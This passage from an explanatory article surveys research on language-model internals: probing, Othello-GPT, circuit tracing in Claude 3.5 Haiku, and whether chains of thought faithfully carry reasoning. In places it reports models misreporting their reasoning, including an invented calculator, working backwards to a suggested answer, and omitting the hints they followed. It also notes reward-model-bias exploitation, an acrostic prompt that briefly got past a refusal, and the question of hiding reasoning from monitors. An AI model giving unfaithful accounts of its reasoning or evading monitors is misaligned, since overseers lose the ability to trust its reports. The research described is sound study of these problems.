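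The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Activations carry a lot of detail about a text, so a probe could probably also learn to tell whether the sentence mentions furniture, which has no bearing on the verb. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which probes found features that a model did not use for its task. The paper adds that a probe is itself a trained model, so it may work out a property that the network never computed. Researchers can partly guard against this by running the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success is not evidence that the trained network learned the property.

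To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the part of the activations that encodes the subject's number, leave the rest alone and let the network finish. If the network now continues with "is", it was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing the number information impaired subject-verb agreement. An edit that merely spoils the output is weak evidence, since random damage would do that too. A specific change that the researchers predicted beforehand is much stronger evidence.

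Interventions can also explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the subject as plural. If shifting the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

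Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It was given no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

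The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. A probe with one more layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on the random network.

The linear probe did badly because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. This rule has the same form as "exclusive or", which no single weighted sum can compute. A linear probe can read the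 board when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty".

For the intervention, Li and colleagues took a partial game and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's reading for one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the edit at several successive layers because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. If the network used its record of the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board.

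After the edit, the network's predictions largely matched the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, they averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The network's predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. In another 1,000 positions that could never arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is especially hard to explain by surface statistics, since no game transcript includes the moves that follow an impossible position.

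Other networks also learn the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test of whether the models had learned the board's layout, and found that the models learned very similar features.

Later work cast doubt on how unified this knowledge is. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that Othello-GPT has a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions. One such rule might cover a single square and a few patterns of recent moves. Nanda and colleagues had already seen hints that the network uses several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Such rules can track the board accurately in ordinary games and still fail in unusual ones. There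 is also no evidence that the network plays out future moves internally, though learning strategy would not have helped the version trained on random games predict moves.

### Inside a commercial language model

Othello-GPT is a small network with a tiny vocabulary and a world that researchers can describe completely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others to produce the answer. They checked the result by suppressing or boosting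 those features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the paper reports that even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The method studies a replacement model that imperfectly reproduces the original network, and it doesn't explain why the network's attention goes to one earlier token over another.

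In their simplest case, the researchers asked the model a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing anything in between. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap shows that the model relied on an internal intermediate step. The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like a memorised association, and the two routes worked in parallel.

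A medical prompt gave a similar result. It described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model had to choose another symptom to ask about. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't name the condition, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders it had also represented. In another diagnosis, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was considering alternatives at all.

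Some of these steps do not depend on the prompt's language. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely the same features for "opposite" and "small", plus separate features for the language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language each time. But the edit needed about six times the features' normal strength, so it may not closely resemble what the model does on its own.

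For arithmetic, the model combines an approximate calculation with an exact one. Given 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process.

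This looks like a bag of heuristics too, but the model can reuse the pieces. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was therefore doing addition even though the text didn't present a sum, but the researchers don't know how it detects that addition is needed.

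The model's written reasoning was sometimes as unreliable as its account of addition. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. Its reasoning described using a calculator, though it had none. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and when the prompt suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and gave the right answer even when the prompt suggested a different one.

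Two findings concern training after pretraining. The model has features for harmful requests in general, which the researchers think fine-tuning built by connecting many specific kinds of harm the model had learned about in pretraining. Its features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. As a result, the model can answer incorrectly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write.

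Lindsey et al. also studied a model their colleagues had trained to score well with a reward model that had known biases. The model added a self-referential verse to its poems, a bias that its training text described but that it was never trained to show. Suppressing the features for these biases cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Alongside this general mechanism, training had produced a fixed habit of adding chocolate to recipes. The model had been trained to show this bias, and most of the effect came from a direct link between recipes and chocolate.

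### How far ahead models plan

Rhyme is a natural test of planning, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end.

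Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The same edit had no effect at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

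They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the method missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. The plan also covers only a single word, one line ahead. Since Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, the result doesn't show that it learned to plan from next-token prediction alone.

In another case, the same model clearly did not plan ahead. A prompt asked it to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Separate groups of features each favoured one letter, but nothing in the activations represented the whole word until the model had written it. The model then began to answer a request it would normally refuse, and stopped only after a sentence.

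Smaller models seem to plan rhymes too. According to the blog post *The Cathedral and the Stones*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found implicit planning in several model families, including models with only 1 billion weights. Adding a vector for a rhyme at the end of one line changed the words leading up to the rhyme in the next line. A reader of the post objected that most of its evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells language models and had not submitted the work to peer review. Maar and colleagues published at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, so the objection is weaker for rhyme planning than for Anthropic's other findings.

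Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to measure planning without looking for particular words. They trained an encoder to compress the activations from a stretch of text into one of a limited number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code $Z_A$ for the activations before the model starts its output and the code $Z_B$ for a later part:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = H(Z_B) - H(Z_B \mid Z_A)$$

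Here $H(Z_B)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the later code, and $H(Z_B \mid Z_A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the earlier code. Suppose each code is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

The models' early activations carried information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about tokens near the next one when local grammar was enough. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't write. Training with multi-token prediction, which improved results on the path-star task, made the models only modestly more forward-looking.

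These measurements are averages over many texts, and the researchers use them only for comparisons within a task. Like probing, the measurements don't show that the model uses the information. An early state could share information with a later one just because both reflect the topic of the text. The rhyme experiments are better evidence of planning because changing the supposed plan led the model to write a different line.

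### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a different task. Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to many other problems.

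The researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tested the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to adopt when a few examples leave many rules possible. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a different quantity calculated from the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. If the network had learned to represent orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have made similar predictions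 for orbits in similar states and different predictions for orbits in different states, but they often did the opposite.

A more direct test used gravity. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

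The strange formulas shouldn't be taken too literally, because a program that fits formulas to data will find one even when the predictions are poor. The test of the force's strength was also unfair in one respect. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the full force from the positions alone. But the network also failed the first test, which didn't depend on mass because the researchers had rescaled the forces in each orbit. They then trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and gave it two known values from each trajectory before testing it on the rest. This produced the formula $m_1/e^r$, which decreases with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

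Predicting the next position in an orbit may not require Newton's laws. Kepler's patterns are enough to continue these orbits, so training put little pressure on the network to represent forces. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

They ran a version of the test on Othello and on a "lattice", a line of five positions along which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. The state is the Othello board or the agent's position. The table shows how consistently models fine-tuned on small datasets gave the same answer for the same state and different answers for different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

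| Model | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, not pretrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Pretraining on Othello did not make the Transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Yet the moves the pretrained models ranked first were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the board, the boards often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal next moves as the real boards. The models also tended to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves.

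This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move. A Transformer can process the whole list of moves at every step, so it needs to compute only as much of the board as the next prediction requires. The result is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT, which showed that its internal representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. A representation can affect predictions and still be of little help in learning a new task from 100 examples.

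These networks were small and trained on a single kind of data, so the study doesn't show that large language models lack general laws. The text that large language models train on states many of those laws outright. The test also requires researchers to specify the laws in advance, so it can show that a network doesn't use Newton's laws, but not what it uses instead.

### From a mechanism to a general ability

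Altering the Othello boards and swapping Texas for California showed that the models concerned compute more than surface statistics. In both experiments, the answers changed as predicted when researchers changed an intermediate step, so both also meet the condition of causal dependence. A few good interventions like these can refute the claim that language models compute only surface statistics, because that claim covers every case.

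The claim that a model reasons in general is much harder to establish this way. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it, and their method explains too few prompts to show how common they are.

A model may contain a general mechanism that doesn't always control its answer. Millière and Buckner cite work by Wu and colleagues on a Transformer trained to trace variables through short programs, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". The model first relied on shallow shortcuts and later learned a procedure that worked for any variables. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found evidence that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of what the syllogisms are about. Other parts of the network can override that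 circuit when the logical conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

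## Does the written chain of thought carry the reasoning?

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, while studying its activations takes access to its weights and a lot of work. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, with calculations, false starts and checks, but this text may not be the record of the model's reasoning that it appears to be. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its own arithmetic, it described carrying the 1, although it had added the numbers in another way. It gave that explanation after answering, whereas a model writes a chain of thought before its answer and so can also use the text to work the answer out.

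### Four properties of a trace

A chain of thought, or trace, can have four properties that people often confuse. It improves accuracy if the model gets more answers right with it than without it. It is logically valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The answer causally depends on it if changing the content of a step changes the answer. The trace is truthful if it correctly describes what led the model to the answer.

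The table shows traces for the problem 17 × 6 + 5, which equals 107. Each trace has exactly one of the four properties.

| Property | A trace with only this property |
|---|---|
| Improves accuracy | A row of dots, which gives the network more room to calculate before it answers |
| Logically valid | "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107", from a model that had already recalled 107 and would have given it anyway |
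| Affects the answer | "My calculator gives 17 × 6 = 112", from a model with no calculator, which then adds 5 and answers 117 |
| Truthful | "I'm guessing", from a model that would have made the same guess without writing this |

### Dots in place of words

The row of dots comes from an experiment in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, where Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a Transformer with four layers and 34 million weights on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, where a total of 10 counts as 0. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the tens digits of the last three numbers add up to 10 and so do the units digits.

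On lists of twelve, models that first went through a row of dots got 100% right. Models that answered immediately got 66%, close to chance, even though they had trained for five times as long. On a second puzzle, which involved counting matching pairs, accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with meaningless filler and 95.1% with written steps.

The dots help because the network runs through all its layers at each one. It can add one pair of numbers at one dot and another pair at the next, then check whether any third number completes a pair. The dots let the model do more calculations in parallel. The fixed number of layers still limits how many it can do in sequence, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed and so, unlike a written step, carries no result back to the bottom layer.

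The models also learned to use dots only when half of their training examples had the sums of all the pairs written out. Models trained on dots alone did no better than when they answered immediately. The same was true in eight runs out of nine when the training used worked solutions in which each step depended on the one before. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests in which filler did not help Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the commercial models of the time. A defender of written reasoning could fairly reply that dots work only after special training and on narrow tasks.

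The part of the reply about special training is now out of date. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without training them to use filler. The prompt contained five examples with filler, then a question, more filler and a request for the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations rose from 18% to 36%. The part about narrow tasks has held up better. These problems need only a few intermediate values, and DeepSeek V3 gained just three points when it had to add two facts. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition.

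Brauer and colleagues then copied the stored activations at the dots from one question's run into the run of another question, which added the same number to a different fact. After the transplant, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The researchers could also decode the intermediate values from the activations at the filler with 82% to 94% accuracy. When a model failed to add two facts correctly, both facts were usually present in the activations, but their sum was missing. The models were therefore working in several steps, though only dots appeared in the text before the answer.

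### Traces from the wrong maze

Dots have no content, so they can't show whether a trace's content matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*. They belong to the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, who proposed the retrieval account. They trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* had explored it, and the resulting path. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every step of the record, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

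Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second set of networks on shuffled records, pairing each maze with the search from a different maze. Networks trained on mazes and paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained with the correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained with shuffled records solved 83.3%, although none of the traces this last group wrote was valid. On a more cave-like type of maze, networks trained with shuffled records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct ones. Shuffling only some of the records gave lower accuracy than shuffling all or none of them. They conclude that the traces help because their form is consistent, regardless of what they mean.

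The experiment shows that a trace can improve accuracy without being valid, but not that valid traces contribute nothing. The networks trained on correct records wrote a fully valid trace for 97.7% of the mazes they solved, an impressive rate given that one illegal step invalidates the whole trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the rate fell to 51.8%, so the networks had not learned a form of A* that generalizes to longer searches. The shuffled traces may have helped much as dots do, by giving the network more positions to compute in, but the experiment did not test that.

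These networks had also never learned a language. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) cite related work in which their group fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that break down into checkable parts. Training on wrong intermediate steps with right final answers gave better results than training on right steps.

### Steps that make no difference

Most people who read traces want to know about ordinary ones, which a reasoning model writes for itself. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, took open reasoning models and measured how much each step of their solutions to maths problems affected the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its answer at that point, and compared the probability of its original answer with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact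 and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The "True-Thinking Score" of a step $s$ is the average size of the two effects:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

If changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are altered, the step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.055. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing the highest-scoring ones quickly ruined it.

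A step can be redundant without being fake. Someone who adds up a bill twice has really checked it, even if the total stays the same. The second half of the score partly accounts for this, because a real check should lead to the right answer even when earlier steps contain errors. In some cases, the model wrote a correct check but ignored it and gave the wrong answer that the altered steps led to. This is much better evidence than redundancy that a check is for show. By shifting the activations at the ignored check, the researchers got the model to correct its answer in up to about half of these cases.

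The score may also miss the effect of an early step that matters only through later ones, because the model must answer straight after the early step. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss causal pathways. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if the score misses some effects of early steps.

Other studies have also found a lot of unnecessary text in reasoning traces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that stopping there shortens traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Steps before that point can be unnecessary too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) examined only the opening part of each trace that was enough for a correct answer. On one set of maths problems,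 27% to 38% of the steps in that part could be removed, depending on the model. A trace can contain unnecessary steps and still carry the reasoning, so these figures are stronger evidence about wasted text than about whether the remaining steps contribute to the answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found that most steps matter when a task can't be done without them. They gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up words, each of the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that required following two to six of these facts in order. The models had to write down each intermediate word. The researchers then replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run where that step had a different word, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new word led to.

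The model with 4 billion weights gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was at a random position. This is a strict test, because damage alone would rarely produce that answer. For the model with 1.7 billion weights the figure was 54.8%, and it fell from 68% on questions with two steps to 30% on those with six. Editing the word in the text instead changed the larger model's answer more often, in 88.2% of cases, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that the usual editing tests exaggerate how much a model relies on its trace.

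These results are compatible with the large share of idle steps in the maths traces. The lookup prompt specified exactly the steps the answer required. On a maths problem, a reasoning model may also write steps it doesn't need, such as restating the question, trying a second method or checking a result it has already settled on.

### What rewards do to the trace

Basic RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it does not directly favour traces that the model uses or that a reader can follow. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised two measures to test this training's effects.

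Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with the probability $p_T$ after all $T$ tokens, and average over every cut:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the trace, the causal importance is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the causal importance is about 0.27 (with base-2 logarithms).

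Sufficiency measures whether the trace is clear enough for someone else to get the answer from it. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. On a puzzle about transforming a grid of numbers, a trace that writes out the grid after each operation would probably pass, while one that only says "mirror the grid, then crop it" would fail because it doesn't include the numbers. A trace can pass with some steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

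Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no earlier reasoning training, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Its accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the grid puzzle, the model's answers became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

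The model may not have needed a trace for some of the puzzles. The researchers trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures were low, this copy scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that wrote traces. On the remaining puzzles, the model that wrote traces was 18 points ahead. So the traces with little causal importance were mostly on puzzles where writing one didn't help.

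The decline is also avoidable. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers had the model imitate 64 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reward training. Afterward, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the imitation, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward improved both and left accuracy about the same.

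Reward training had mixed effects on validity in the maze experiments too. In the networks trained on correct records of the cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of solved mazes with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other type of maze, Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy improved and validity stayed at 97% to 98%.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

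A chain of thought may include steps that affect the answer and still omit what decided it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours that option. If the model picks it, they check whether the hint appears in the chain of thought.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the trace nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. The final answer failed to acknowledge it in more than half, so acknowledgements were considerably more common in the traces than in the answers, which are what users normally read. In an extreme case from *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and none of its answers. Chen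 and colleagues had reported lower rates in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of that work, reasoning models often disclosed the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time, though far more often in some settings.

The exact rates depend heavily on who or what judges the responses. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of the responses as faithful and another rated 82.6%. Even so, some traces clearly omit a decisive influence. A model that takes a professor's opinion as evidence and then presents only its own calculation has misreported its reasons, but it may well have reasoned in deciding to trust the professor.

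### Three readings of the evidence

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do get better results, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them and that much of it is unnecessary. The experiments support all three claims, none of which assumes a particular explanation of how the text helps.

Kambhampati has such an account. He thinks the traces prompt retrieval, much as someone might mumble to jog their memory, where it hardly matters which words they use. Kambhampati and colleagues put a version of this formally. For a task $T$ there may be some extra text $A$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

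$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

Training then teaches the model to produce a suitable $A$ for each task, and $A$ doesn't have to make sense to a person. This fits the shuffled mazes and the dots well. But a valid derivation that the model uses step by step would also satisfy the inequality, so satisfying it doesn't show whether the model is retrieving or reasoning.

Kambhampati also argues that a language model probably isn't describing its reasoning step by step before it gives a solution, because that would be much harder than guessing the solution. For problems with many dependent steps and no shortcut, the theory suggests the opposite, because the network can write down the next step more easily than it can work through all the steps in a single pass.

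Kambhampati's group mainly disputes the belief that users can read a trace as an explanation, and the evidence supports the group on this point. The group describes an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers themselves saw either the answer alone or the answer with its trace. Those who saw the trace were more likely to accept wrong answers.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary can contain a valid proof, but outsiders can't use it to test which of the original steps mattered or what those steps left out.

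This secrecy also makes it hard to answer a common objection to the negative results, which is that they come mostly from small open models. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher interviewed accepted that such findings may not carry over to the best commercial systems. The objection is strong for the maze networks and the 3-billion-weight model in the reward study. It is weaker for the work on decorative steps, which included models of up to 1.1 trillion weights, and for the filler experiments on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, and the larger of the two lookup models relied more on what it wrote, so the best systems may well use their traces more. But nobody outside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can check their systems, because all three withhold the raw text.

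### Reasoning without a truthful report

A trace that misreports how a model reached its answer doesn't show that the model didn't reason. DeepSeek V3 retrieved a fact and used it in a sum even when there were only dots between the question and its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a classic 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that people's explanations of their own thinking may also reveal little about it, but few would conclude that people don't reason. The causal steps that reasoning requires can be in the activations, in the text or partly in both.

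How much of the reasoning must appear in the text depends on the problem. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass, the model has to write down some intermediate results to solve it reliably. It could write them in a form that nobody can read, and rewarding only the answer does nothing to prevent that. But Emmons and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get significant help.

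## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or bring out what pretraining left?

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, persuaded many researchers that rewards could teach a model new ways to reason. According to Yue and colleagues, it was the first model with public weights to match or surpass OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a base model without first training it to imitate worked solutions. A model that learns to check and revise its answers this way seems to have found those habits by trial and error, much as AlphaGo Zero found strong Go moves by playing against itself.

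But AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, while a language model starts from pretraining. A base model may already solve hard problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning would then only have to make it solve them more often. Researchers have reached conflicting answers on whether reinforcement learning does only this or also adds new ability.

### How a reward changes the model

Most of the studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that scores each attempt at a problem against the others in its group. The full formula for this score, called the advantage of attempt $i$, is

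$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.4 and the single failure gets −2.6. A success therefore changes the model much more when successes are rare.

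Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any wrong turns that came before it. To stop one batch of attempts from changing the model too much, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability divided by the old, and "clip" keeps that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further benefit.

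A group needs at least one success to provide any training signal. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 1,250 does, so the model learns little from the problems it most needs to learn from.

### One attempt or 256

Average accuracy can't show whether training has made new problems solvable, because it also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

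$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reward training, it solves six of them 60% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 36% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

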